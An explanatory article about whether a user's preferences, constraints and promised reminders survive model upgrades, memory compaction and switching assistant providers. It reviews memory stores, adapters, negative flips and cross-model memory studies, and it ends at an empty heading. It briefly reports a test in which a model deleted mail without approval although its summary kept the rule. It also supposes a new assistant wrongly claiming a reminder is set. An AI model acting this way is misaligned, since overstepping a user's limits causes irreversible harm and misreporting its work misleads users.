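# Do a user's preferences and constraints survive when an AI assistant is replaced?

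## What an assistant learns about a user and where it is kept

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model, which generates text, and the software its provider built around the model. That software stores past conversations, fetches notes about the user, connects the model to a mailbox or calendar, and starts tasks at set times. Over months of use, an assistant accumulates a lot of personal information, such as how long answers should be, which foods to avoid, and what the assistant may do without asking. Users type some of this into a settings page, but they mention much of it in passing during conversations.

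Providers often change the model behind an assistant. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, and *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) counts at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. Users also switch to another company's assistant, and during a long task the software may replace the conversation so far with a short summary. A *successor* is whatever takes over from the old assistant, whether that is a new version, another company's product, a model trained on the old one's answers, or a new session that works from a summary.

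### Preferences, constraints and commitments

Hanna, an invented user, has had the same assistant for eight months. She wants short answers in metric units, and she has a nut allergy. She has told the assistant never to delete or send mail without her approval. The assistant has told her it will remind her every Friday to hand in her timesheet.

The short answers and metric units are *preferences*, meaning what a user favors among acceptable answers. A distance in miles can be correct, and Hanna would put up with it.

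Her rule about mail is a *constraint*, an instruction from the user that limits what the assistant may do until she withdraws it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such instructions side constraints and give a practical test for them: removing the instruction leaves the main task the same but changes the acceptable ways of doing it. Hanna wants a tidy inbox with or without her rule, but the rule determines whether the assistant may delete the old newsletters or only list them. Wang and colleagues treat preferences as one type of side constraint. It helps to separate the two when replacing an assistant, because losing a preference produces an irritating answer, while losing a constraint can produce an action that nobody can undo.

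The Friday reminder is a *commitment*, something the assistant has said it will do or refrain from doing later. This time the words came from the assistant. The tool that Wang and colleagues propose collects rules only from the user's messages, so it could miss a promise that appears only in a reply.

Hanna's allergy is a fact about her and fits none of these definitions. Its effect depends on the request, since it rules out an almond cake but doesn't affect a spreadsheet. She can turn it into a constraint by writing "suggest no food that contains nuts".

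All of this is specific to Hanna, but providers also train in safety behaviour that applies to everybody. In explaining its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), OpenAI distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. A hard rule prohibits helping a user with a bomb, whereas a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can generally switch off the default against abuse. Anthropic uses the phrase "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours in which Claude should never engage. The word "constraints" has a different meaning there, because Hanna can lift her own rule about mail but no user can lift Anthropic's. A new model's refusal to help with a bomb is also no evidence that it will ask Hanna before it deletes something.

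### Where the assistant can keep them

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what text the model generates from a given input. Ordinary use, including Hanna's conversations, doesn't change them. Unless someone trains her wishes into the weights, the model must receive those wishes as text every time.

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Wang and colleagues built most of their tests around a window of 128,000 tokens and mention newer models with up to a million. A rule that Hanna states in a conversation stays in the window as long as the whole conversation fits. When the history nears the limit, many systems apply *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history. After that, the mail rule remains in the window only if the summary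 includes it.

A *memory store* holds information from past sessions outside the model, and the software shows the model parts of it that seem relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two kinds of memory. Saved memories are separate details that persist even if the user deletes the chat they came from. Information drawn from the chat history can change as ChatGPT updates it. ChatGPT does not keep every detail, and the memory summary that a user can open is also incomplete, so Hanna cannot treat it as a full list. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory as individual topics that the user can read and edit. Google lets Gemini draw on past chats, the user's written instructions and connected apps such as Gmail and Photos, so the model could receive a fact from Hanna's email that she never mentioned to it.

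Whether an assistant stores the allergy depends largely on the provider's policy. By default, Claude does not save health topics. It shows a notice the first time it declines to save one, and if the user then turns the setting on, it saves health topics from then on but does not go back to add earlier ones. Hanna may have mentioned nuts a dozen times in eight months and still have no entry for them. OpenAI, by contrast, gives dietary preferences as an example of what ChatGPT can use from memory to refine a web search.

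*Standing instructions* are text that the user writes once in the settings for use in every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others. Changes take effect immediately in both existing and new chats. Hanna's preferences, allergy and mail rule would take up about a hundred characters.

An assistant that says "I will remind you every Friday" can only do so if software starts it each Friday. ChatGPT does this with *scheduled tasks*, which have their own list and limits (three active tasks on the free plan, 15 on the largest). OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that deleting or archiving the associated chat pauses the task, so Hanna could lose her reminder by tidying up old chats, even if the model stayed the same. A task that has to send a message may also pause until the user approves it, which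 would matter if she wanted her reminder by email.

Developers can also train a user's habits into weights. The usual method keeps a general *base model* unchanged and adds an *adapter*, a small set of extra trained weights. Most adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA adds to W the product BA of two thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, B and A together contain 64,000. The adapter that Chen and colleagues describe for a base model of 1.7 billion weights has 17.4 million, about one per cent as many, and takes up 35 megabytes. They train such adapters on one person's history, such as the tags that person gives to films. An adapter could learn Hanna's preference for short answers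 in the same way, but nobody could read her rule about mail in the adapter's file.

The last place a user's preferences could be kept is the base model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. But everybody shares the resulting model, and Hanna's chats are a tiny part of what goes into it, so she cannot rely on it to retain a rule that is specific to her.

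### What each successor inherits

Developers can make a successor by *distillation*, training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to compressing large models into smaller ones and describes a later use in which the old version of a model teaches the new one. The student has only the teacher's outputs to learn from, and if those outputs answered other people's requests, they contain no record of what Hanna asked for.

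| Place | New version, same provider | Another company's product | Distilled model | New session from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Usually carries over | Only what the user copies | Only if the product supplies it | The summary replaces it |
| Summary | Carries over if the software keeps it | Only what the user copies | Only if the product supplies it | Yes, as the main record |
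| Memory store | Usually carries over | Through export and import | Only if the product supplies it | Yes, if memory is on |
| Standing instructions | Carry over | The user pastes them in | Only if the product supplies them | Yes |
| Scheduled task | Stays with the account | No, the user sets it up again | Stays if the product is the same | Keeps running separately |
| Adapter | Needs retraining or transfer | No | Its effects may pass through the answers | Yes, if the model is the same |
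| Model weights | New or altered weights | Different weights | Behaviour passes in part, through the answers | Yes, if the model is the same |

The upper rows hold text, which moves easily within one company. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it assigned users' existing conversations to newer models by default. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that background the user has shared can carry over, while tone or style may change. Anthropic moved its users to a new memory system in 2026. Until September 9, it let anyone who suspected something was missing export the old memory and paste the missing part into the new system.

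A user who switches to another company's assistant has to do more of the transfer themselves. Anthropic lets users import and export memory, a feature it labels experimental. A ChatGPT data export includes custom instructions but leaves out scheduled tasks, so Hanna's file would contain her preferences but not her Friday reminder.

An adapter fits only one version of one base model, and Echterhoff and colleagues assume that every adapter must be retrained when the base model is replaced. Chen and colleagues use the old personalised model to train a new adapter, so they don't need the user's original labels.

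### Retention and compliance

The table shows *retention*, which is whether a preference or constraint is still present in what the successor receives. *Compliance* is whether the successor follows it. Anyone can check whether a written rule was retained by reading the text, but checking compliance requires observing the successor's behaviour. A successor may ignore a rule it received, or happen to follow one it didn't receive.

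Wang and colleagues measured separately whether a rule survives when a history is shortened and whether the model then follows it. They inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens stitched together from real ChatGPT conversations, shortened the histories by several methods, and had a model choose between two replies, one of which obeyed the rule. On average, only 1.1% of the shortened histories still contained the rule, and the model chose the obedient reply 53.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers added the rule after the summary, the figure rose to 94.4%. A model can also break a rule that its summary kept. In the same group's mailbox test, the model deleted mail without approval in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the rule, and deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 whose summary had lost it.

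Because the model can pick the reply that follows the rule by luck, Wang and colleagues also measure how often it does so when it has never received the rule. If that rate is *n*, the rate after compaction is *c*, and the rate with the rule added after the summary is *u*, then their *effective retention* is (*c* − *n*) / (*u* − *n*). A value of 1 means that the model picked that reply as often after compaction as when the rule was added after the summary, and 0 means that it did so only as often as when it had never received the rule.

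Outside a laboratory, it is harder to tell whether an assistant has kept a user's rule or is following it by luck. A successor that has lost Hanna's mail rule may go for weeks without deleting a message because no request calls for it. Lost preferences are even harder to detect, since the new model may happen to write short answers for everyone. OpenAI also scores memory and behaviour separately. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's 2026 figures for ChatGPT as 82.8% for factual recall and 71.3% for adherence to preferences.

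### Negative flips

A new model can be better overall and still fail at things the old one did well. Suppose Hanna's old assistant gets 80 of 100 test requests right and the new one gets 85. The new one fails 8 of the 80 requests that the old one got right, and each of these failures is a *negative flip*. Its total still rises because it gets 13 of the old one's 20 failures right. The number of negative flips can't be worked out from the two totals alone, because a rise from 80 to 85 is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 15 of them.

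Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure for programs that classify images in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained one program twice from different random starting points. Both versions got 78.3% of the test images right, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. Sheng and Lu (2026) give an example from language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an older model chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

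Studies calculate negative flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues, and later Echterhoff and colleagues, divide the number of flips by all cases, which for Hanna gives 8/100, or 8%. Sheng and Lu, like Chen and colleagues, divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 8/80, or 10%. Dividing the first rate by the old model's accuracy gives the second (0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10). For the same number of flips, the gap widens as the old model's accuracy falls. If it had been right on only 40 requests, the two rates would be 8% and 20%. Rates from different studies can therefore be compared directly only if they use the same denominator.

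The result also depends on what the test counts as right. In their film-tagging test, Chen and colleagues count an answer as right if it matches the tag the user chose, so a negative flip measures lost personalisation. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that an ordinary answer key misses a change from a short correct answer to a long correct one, and also a change from one wrong answer to another, which can upset a user who has learned to work around the old mistake. A test for Hanna would therefore have to fail an assistant that gives a correct answer in miles, or that deletes anything without asking her while tidying her inbox.

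## Giving stored memory to a new model

When a provider replaces the model behind Hanna's assistant, her memory store usually stays in place, so the new model works from a record that a different model made. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured how well this works. They had two models build memory stores from the same histories, then had each model answer questions from its own store and from the other's. They call the model that builds a store the *writer* and the model that uses it the *reader*.

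### Four formats and where each can fail

A full transcript keeps every message, but the new model must process the whole history for each question, and months of conversation may not fit in its context window.

Searchable chunks are short pieces of the transcript, about 512 characters each in this study. A separate model, the *embedder*, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. These vectors form an index. The embedder also turns each question into a vector, and the software gives the reader the eight chunks whose vectors are closest to it. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

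Model-written notes are short, readable summaries in ordinary language, but their content depends on the model that writes them. Hanna's rule about mail might become "ask before deleting or sending mail" or "careful with email", or it might not appear.

Records under a fixed schema consist of a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Project A, deadline, Friday". The schema is a list of permitted relations that every model shares, and the writer only fills in the values. "Hanna, units, metric" would fit easily, but her mail rule would fit only if the designer had included a relation for actions that need approval.

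A fact can be lost at any of four steps. The writer may omit it. The index may hold a vector that is incompatible with the current embedder. The search may rank the right passage too low for the reader to receive it. Or the reader may have the fact in its context window and still answer wrongly. Hanna would see the same wrong answer in all four cases and would probably blame the new model.

### Each model reading the other's memory

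Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The questions covered plain facts, facts that changed over time, contradictions, chains of several facts, and people or things with more than one name. The answers were random codes, so a model could not produce them from its training or by chance, and a program could check them exactly. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, are small and have public weights. The table gives the percentage of questions that each answered correctly.

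| Memory | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71.2 | 91.1 |
| Searchable chunks | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Llama's notes | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama's fixed-schema records | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen's fixed-schema records | 84.5 | 98.8 |

With notes, the score depends mostly on which model wrote them. Qwen's notes give about 47% whichever model reads them, and Llama's give between 34% and 38%. Qwen therefore scores 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scores 9.9 points higher with Qwen's. A preliminary check suggests this is because Qwen's notes keep more of the evidence that the questions need. With an allowance of 160 kibibytes, they kept 85.6% of it, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space.

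Changing which model wrote the records made almost no difference. The schema fixes how each fact is presented, so the reader doesn't depend on another model's choice of what to mention or how to phrase it. But Goyal and Ray built the schema from the same fields they used to generate the histories, so every fact had a matching field, which isn't guaranteed in real conversations. The two readers also searched the records differently from the notes, so the format alone may not explain the whole gap.

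To express what a reader keeps, Goyal and Ray divide its accuracy with the inherited store by its accuracy with a store of its own, after subtracting from both the accuracy expected by chance:

retained performance = (*inherited* − *chance*) / (*own* − *chance*)

Guessing would score practically zero here because the answers are random codes. Qwen scores 0.339 with Llama's notes and 0.472 with its own, a ratio of 0.72. Llama scores 0.475 with Qwen's notes and 0.376 with its own, a ratio of 1.26. Dividing by the new model's score with its own notes separates damage to the memory from the model's general ability. The ratio can also make a bad format look good, since Llama still gets more than half of the questions wrong at 1.26.

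Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions and required each effect to exceed five points. The two that failed were that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance when the writer changed, and that notes would lose at least five points more than records. The estimates were −1.47 and −1.51, slightly opposite to what they predicted. Both estimates average the two directions of the swap, so a 28% loss in one direction nearly cancels a 26% gain in the other. A provider replacing a model makes only one of these moves. If it moved from Llama to Qwen, the average would wrongly suggest that its users had little to lose.

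These results come from one pair of small models and one kind of scripted history. A larger writer model would probably omit less, and the effects may differ in size for the assistants people use now, but the method of testing each direction separately still applies.

### When half of the index is old

A provider may also replace the embedder, with or without changing the model that answers. Vectors from two embedders shouldn't be mixed, because each embedder places the same text at a different point. Goyal and Ray moved from version 1.0 to version 1.5 of the embedder bge-large-en. Both versions produce 1,024 numbers for each text, so a database accepts a mixture of old and new vectors without raising an error.

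The readers answered 42.6% of the questions correctly with the old index and 54.5% after the researchers had run every chunk through the new embedder, a gain of 11.90 points. With an index that was half old and half new, the gain was only 4.96 points. An engineer watching for errors or a drop in quality would not have noticed that more than half of the possible gain was missing, because the service kept running and accuracy rose a little. This was one of the two predictions that held.

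The assistant might look up Hanna's stored rules when she asks it to clear out her inbox. If the mail rule still has an old vector, it could rank ninth when the software passes on only eight passages. The assistant would then not receive the rule, even though anyone who checked the store would find it there.

Goyal and Ray recommend building a complete second index with the new embedder and switching to it once it is finished. At a minimum, they recommend keeping the two sets of vectors apart and searching each with the embedder that made it. Re-embedding one of their histories cost about 1.3 cents.

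### Where the information goes missing

A developer can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed. Goyal and Ray separated the steps by giving the reader progressively better evidence. The reader first answered in the normal way. They then gave it only the stored items that should contain the answer, which removed search errors. Finally, they gave it the original event from the history, which also removed writing errors. Any remaining errors came from the reader or the difficulty of the question.

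With notes, average accuracy was 41.6% in normal use, 45.2% when the model was given the right notes, and 91.9% when it was given the original event. About 80% of the shortfall from perfect accuracy therefore came from writing the notes, 6% from the search, and 14% from the reading. With chunks, the same three figures were 55.0%, 91.4% and 91.9%, so 81% of the shortfall came from the search and almost none from the stored text. The test used a simple search without a second ranking step, and a better search would presumably find more.

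Goyal and Ray tested whether the notes contained the facts but in a style that was hard for the other model to use. They had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style. Accuracy fell slightly in both directions, by 1.2 points when Qwen did the rewriting and by 4.2 when Llama did. Llama rewrote only 42% of the notes it was supposed to, and it dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. The test was incomplete, but its results don't support the idea that phrasing was the problem.

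### Repair and the price of keeping the original

If the writer left a fact out, no later model can recover it from the notes. Goyal and Ray tested this by trying to repair each set of notes, once from the notes alone and once from the original history. They counted a repair as successful if the new reader regained at least 90% of the accuracy it had with a fresh store of its own.

Repair from the notes alone failed for all 48 histories, in both directions and at every budget. With the original history, Qwen repaired 34 of the 48 stores it inherited from Llama, at a median cost of $0.76. Raising the target to 99% cut the number to 22. Llama repaired none, because it reached its output length limit before finishing each time. However, the averages in the table show that Llama already did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so it made sense to leave them unrepaired. Averaged over both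 directions and all budgets, repair from the history beat repair from the notes by 8.9 points, and this was the other prediction that held.

The 90% target is also lower than it sounds, because Qwen answered only 47.2% of questions correctly with its own notes. Reaching the target means answering a little over 42% correctly. Fixed-schema records were easier to restore, and all 48 stores reached the target in each direction with almost no work.

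Keeping the original history is therefore useful, but it means that Hanna's provider holds eight months of her conversations, including her allergy, the contents of her mail and a good deal about the people who write to her. Goyal and Ray suggest an encrypted copy with limited access and a clear deletion date. After that date, nobody can use the history to repair the notes. It would make sense to test a new model on the old store before deleting anything, because even tidy notes may have missed something that matters.

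Deleting the transcript doesn't remove the privacy problem either. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested stores of items that a model had derived from a person's records. Every store it measured still leaked information after the person had revoked an agent's permission to see that information. Such a store can also hold the employers and home cities of the user's contacts, who never agreed to this.

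A much smaller archive might be enough for preferences and constraints. Hanna's mail rule is one sentence. If the software kept that sentence in her own words, with its date, it could delete the rest of the conversation, and a new model could still check the notes against the original. None of these experiments tested an archive like this, and it would work only if the software recognised the sentence as a rule when she wrote it.

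### Systems designed for a change of model

*MIGRO* (2026) presents a memory system that stores each message verbatim instead of summarizing it, along with its speaker, time and place in the order of events. Only the index used to find messages can be approximate. The stated reason is that nobody knows, when a message is stored, which questions will come later. Suppose a user sets a project's budget at 17, then changes it to 18 and later to 19. If the system keeps only the latest figure, even a better model can't recover the original budget from it.

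The tests used LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Larger Qwen models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, scored 55.5, 60.4 and 62.3 with a memory store built by Qwen3-4B, and 55.7, 60.3 and 61.8 when each built its own store from the full history. Inheriting a store made almost no difference to the scores, even across model families. Mistral 7B scored 45.5 with the inherited store and 45.2 with its own, and a Phi model scored 49.7 with either. Mistral scored well below the 54.1 of the Qwen model that built the store, but because it did no better with its own store, the gap shows that Mistral is worse at answering questions from a store, not that memory was lost in the transfer.

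A new model also has to add to the store it inherits. In *MIGRO*, a receiving model that continued writing into the old store scored 45.13, against 45.19 after a complete rebuild. Storing a million-token history exactly took only about 1.9 megabytes, so the case for replacing a user's history with notes has to rest on privacy or the resources needed to read the full history, rather than on disk space.

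One difficulty is that the system stores text in the pieces the original model used, so it has to convert them for each new model. Without the step that joins fragments back into words, Mistral's score fell from 45.5 to 40.0. Handing over ordinary text would avoid this conversion.

Exact storage also leaves more work for the model that reads the memory. On a test with histories of a million tokens, the system scored 66.9 for extracting facts, but only 39.6 for resolving contradictions and 37.4 for putting events in order. If Hanna lifted her mail rule in May for a big clear-out and restored it in June, a perfect archive would record the rule and both changes, but the assistant would still have to work out that the rule now applies.

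In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained software to adapt the memory to whichever model will use it. The software is meant for tasks in which several models take turns. One small model rewrites the current model's findings before they are stored, and another rewrites the stored memory for the next model. Both receive a short profile of the model concerned. In one example, the stored text gave the birth years of two film directors. The software presented them as a table for one model and as a chain of evidence to follow step by step for another.

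On three sets of questions that require combining several facts, the software of Yang and colleagues raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, to 65.8, 61.0 and 34.2. The best competing method on each set reached 55.2, 51.4 and 21.5. The gains are large, but the sets had only 159, 67 and 62 questions. On all three, removing the rewriting done during storage hurt results more than removing the rewriting done during reading. This is consistent with Goyal and Ray's view that the writing step matters most. It doesn't contradict their failed attempt to restyle notes, because Yang and colleagues' software works while the original evidence is still available. Yang and colleagues also replaced some or all of the models with six that were not used in training the software. The software stayed ahead on one set of questions at every level of replacement and on another at most levels.

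This kind of adaptation can conflict with a user's preferences. In the example with the film directors, the memory software ended the text for Gemini with "Short answer only." That instruction suits a quiz question, but it would contradict the wishes of a user who had asked for full explanations. Yang and colleagues also report that the software sometimes shortens the stored evidence so much that a needed fact is lost.

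### What coding agents pass on

Coding agents, which write and test software on their own, often keep a memory of lessons from earlier tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave some agents lessons that other models had collected. GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of tasks without memory and 54.3% with its own. It solved 51.8% with lessons from DeepSeek V3.2, about a tenth of the gain from its own memory, and 52.8% with lessons from Qwen3-Coder, just under half of that gain. With GPT-5-mini's lessons, DeepSeek got 60% of the gain it got from its own memory, and Qwen3-Coder got all of it. These shares are rough because a model's own memory never added more than three percentage points.

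Format mattered here too, but the ranking was the reverse of Goyal and Ray's. In a test with GPT-5-mini's own memories from other kinds of task, short general lessons helped most and raw logs of past commands helped least. One agent ran into an error because it copied commands from an old log that didn't suit the new task.

The results differ because the tests reward different kinds of memory. A coding agent benefits from habits that apply anywhere, such as running a quick test after each change, and Kim and colleagues told the writer to leave out specific files and details. A user's constraint, however, consists of specific details. If a writer generalised Hanna's rule in the same way, it might store "be careful with email", which would transfer well to any model but would no longer tell it to wait for her approval. Good results for transferring skills are therefore weak evidence about whether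 a user's rules will survive.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, studied memory that affects when an agent holds back, which is somewhat closer to a constraint. Some of their questions had no answer, for instance because they rested on a false premise, and the agent was supposed to decline or ask for clarification. The researchers swapped memories between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, using four methods of building memory. In six of the eight combinations, the agent did better with the other model's memory than with none, and in four of the eight it did better than with its own. But this caution was a general habit that would be right for any user, whereas under a rule such as Hanna's, the agent has to hold back when most users might want it to go ahead.

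### Tests that involve preferences

Almost all the research so far concerns facts or skills. Xu and colleagues used data closest to what a personal assistant stores. They generated a year of mail, chats, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes for each of several invented people, and had a model derive 48 items from them. Most were plain facts, such as the person's diet, employer and home city. Six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" might be anyone the person had met in a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks.

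The researchers then replaced the writer three times, with a model of the same size, a larger one and a smaller one. Each time, at least 97% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 depended on the person's own definitions, although such items made up only an eighth of the store. A high overall score can therefore hide losses concentrated in the items specific to the user.

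These items are fragile because the model has to find many records and count them correctly. When an item's value changed, the four small models that Xu and colleagues tested worked out the new value correctly at most a quarter of the time, whereas an exact calculation got at least 91% right. A stronger model narrows the gap. When both could see every relevant record, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% and Qwen3.5-9B reached 7.1%. Having a model turn the definition into a small program that does the counting also helped a great deal.

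A store should therefore keep the user's definition and the information about what each item depends on, as well as the result. When Xu and colleagues exported a store with this information, the importing software performed as well as the original. Without it, the importing software detected no later changes. A list of Hanna's important contacts moved without it would look fine at first but slowly go out of date.

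Even this test checks only whether the assistant can state an item, not whether it acts on that item, so the test measures retention more than compliance.

Other work measures preferences, but without handing memory from one model to another. *MIGRO* reports a score of 79.6 for following preferences on its million-token histories, with the same model writing and reading the memory. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether assistants choose the way of interacting a particular user prefers. For one user and one type of preference, with memory kept in files, the share of correct choices ranged from 33.3% to 94.4% depending on the model. This gap suggests that a good memory format won't protect a user's preferences by itself. To find out how replacing the model affects them, someone would have to give one model's files to another and repeat the test.

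*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) proposes giving a new model a written summary of the user's preferences. A specially trained model writes the summary from the user's history, and any other model can read it. The summary can be updated from the old version and the latest conversations, without going back to the full history. That saves work, but a preference that drops out of one version comes back only if the user happens to show it again. It would be wise to have the user read the summary while the original conversations still exist, given how much Goyal and Ray's notes lost when they were written.

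## Moving to another company's assistant

If Hanna's provider only replaces the model, her memory store stays where it is. If she moves to another company, she has to transfer its contents herself. With a *summary import*, she pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about her. She pastes that reply into the new assistant. With an *archive import*, she downloads a file of her past chats from the old company and uploads it to the new one. As of late 2026, Claude accepts summaries, and Gemini accepts summaries and archives. OpenAI appears to offer no tool for importing from a rival into ChatGPT.

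### What the import tools request and what stays behind

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the full text of a prompt for the user's old assistant. The prompt asks for the user's instructions about how to respond, personal details (name, location, job, family and interests), projects and goals, tools and programming languages, preferences and corrections, and anything else the assistant has stored. It also asks the assistant to keep the user's own words where possible, date each entry and leave nothing out. The user pastes the reply into Claude's settings, and Claude extracts what it judges to be the key information and saves it as separate entries. The import tool works on every plan, including the free one, on the web and in the desktop app. Anthropic lists no excluded regions.

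*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced Gemini's import tools in March. According to *Google Fires Back in AI Chatbot Portability War With Memory Import Tool* (Intelligibberish, 2026), Google's prompt has five categories: demographics, interests and preferences, relationships, dated events and plans, and instructions. Neither company's list includes promises the old assistant made, although a promise with a date might be included under Google's "events and plans".

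Moving an archive takes longer. A ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the user has 24 hours to download it once the link arrives. Anthropic sets the same limit, and Claude users can't start an export from the phone app. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini accepts .zip files of up to 5 GB, at most five a day, and may need another day to process them.

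Gemini imports only the text of the chats. Google says that project files don't transfer, and neither do images and files that the old app generated. So Hanna shouldn't assume that Gemini will apply the custom instructions in her ChatGPT export.

Someone moving to ChatGPT can still paste a summary into a chat and ask ChatGPT to remember it, or copy the important parts into the custom instructions. OpenAI describes how to move an exported chat archive only between two personal ChatGPT accounts. The user uploads the file to a new conversation, where ChatGPT can consult it. The old chats don't reappear in the sidebar, and settings, memories, files and GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT) stay in the old account. Since users can't move a GPT even between two accounts at the same company, someone who switches companies will probably have to rebuild a custom assistant by hand.

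Google restricts its import tools to adults with personal accounts. At the end of April 2026, its help page also excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as the launch announcement had done. Google was still promoting both kinds of import on November 19, in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026). Users in Europe may want to check whether the option appears in their settings before they cancel their old service.

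### A summary is a self-report

With a summary import, the old assistant selects which details about Hanna to include, and the new one selects which to keep. Hanna controls only the text transferred between them.

The old assistant may not have access to everything when it writes its summary. Mem, a note-taking service with a similar import, warns that an assistant can summarise only the history and memory it can reach from that conversation or account. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when that seems likely to improve the answer. A request for everything contains few specifics to search for, so a rule that ChatGPT would find if Hanna mentioned her inbox may not come up when she asks what it knows about her.

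ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources OpenAI doesn't display individually. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but OpenAI doesn't promise a complete reply. Anthropic's prompt ends by asking the old assistant to confirm whether it has listed everything. The same model answers using the same information, so its confirmation is weak evidence that it retrieved every entry.

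A user leaving Claude can copy the stored topics from the settings instead of relying on Claude's self-report. Anthropic also includes these topics in its data exports. But each project has a separate memory, so a rule that Hanna gave inside a project may be missing from the general list. She would need to check every project.

A self-report can also contain things the user never said. Caswell (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the profile includes such things. When DeepakNess (2026) ran Anthropic's prompt in Gemini, the reply included entries the blogger hadn't expected, such as the exact model of a small computer they owned. The blogger was pleased, but an assistant can also guess wrongly. Gaertner (2026) argues in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that a memory log holds more of what a system decided people meant than of what they said. Once Hanna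 pastes such a guess into a new assistant, it looks just like something she stated herself. The same problem arises when a model rewrites its own memory.

Some of what made the old assistant feel familiar may never have been stored in its memory. If it wrote short answers because its model tends to, the summary would contain no instruction for the new assistant to do the same.

The new assistant then selects what to keep. On its help page, Anthropic warns that Claude focuses on work and may drop unrelated personal details, and that it may not always take in what the user pastes. On a marketing page, *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises a first conversation that "feels like your hundredth". The help page is the better guide for anyone with something important to move.

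After the import, Anthropic offers a button that lets users ask Claude what it has learned about them. Claude's answer is another self-report. Reading the saved entries in the memory panel takes longer but shows what Claude actually stored.

### Hanna's allergy, mail rule and reminder

Suppose Hanna moves from ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic's prompt has no heading for health, so ChatGPT would have to mention her nut allergy under personal details or in the final catch-all category. Even if it does, Claude might not save the allergy from the text she pastes, because it doesn't store health topics by default and an allergy has little to do with work. The health setting isn't retroactive, so Hanna should turn it on before she imports anything. After importing, she should check that Claude saved the allergy, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the setting applies to imported text.

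Her mail rule fits the prompt better, but not perfectly. The prompt includes "never do Y" as an example, but under instructions about how to respond, alongside tone, format and style, while her rule is about what the assistant does. ChatGPT might list the rule under those instructions, put it under corrections, or leave it out as a detail of one old conversation. Even if ChatGPT lists it, Claude could shorten "never delete or send mail without my approval" to something vaguer when it extracts the key information.

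If the old chat still exists, an archive import into Gemini would carry over the exact sentence in which Hanna stated the rule. But when she asks for a tidy inbox, Gemini would have to find that sentence among thousands of others, and then treat a message addressed to a different assistant as an instruction that still applies. Google doesn't say whether Gemini does this.

ChatGPT's software may also have helped enforce Hanna's rule. Its scheduled tasks can now start when a new Gmail message arrives, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, actions that require approval pause until the user reviews them. If this pause prevented unwanted deletions, Hanna never found out whether the model would have followed her rule without it. The pause is part of ChatGPT, so it won't carry over when she switches. Before connecting her mailbox to a new assistant, she should check its approval settings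 as well as its memory.

The Friday reminder is the easiest to lose, because the summary can mention it without recreating it. The new assistant might then tell Hanna that the reminder is in place when the new product has no such task. ChatGPT users can share a scheduled task for someone else to make an independent copy, but the copy also runs in ChatGPT. Hanna has to create the task again in the new product, and she would be wise to keep the old one running until the new one has worked at least once.

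For all three, it is safest to write the text herself. "Suggest no food that contains nuts" and "never delete or send mail without my approval" take a minute to type into the new assistant's standing instructions, and they then don't depend on what the old model recalls or what the new one selects. The import is more useful for the hundreds of small things she wouldn't think to write down.

### No published measure of accuracy

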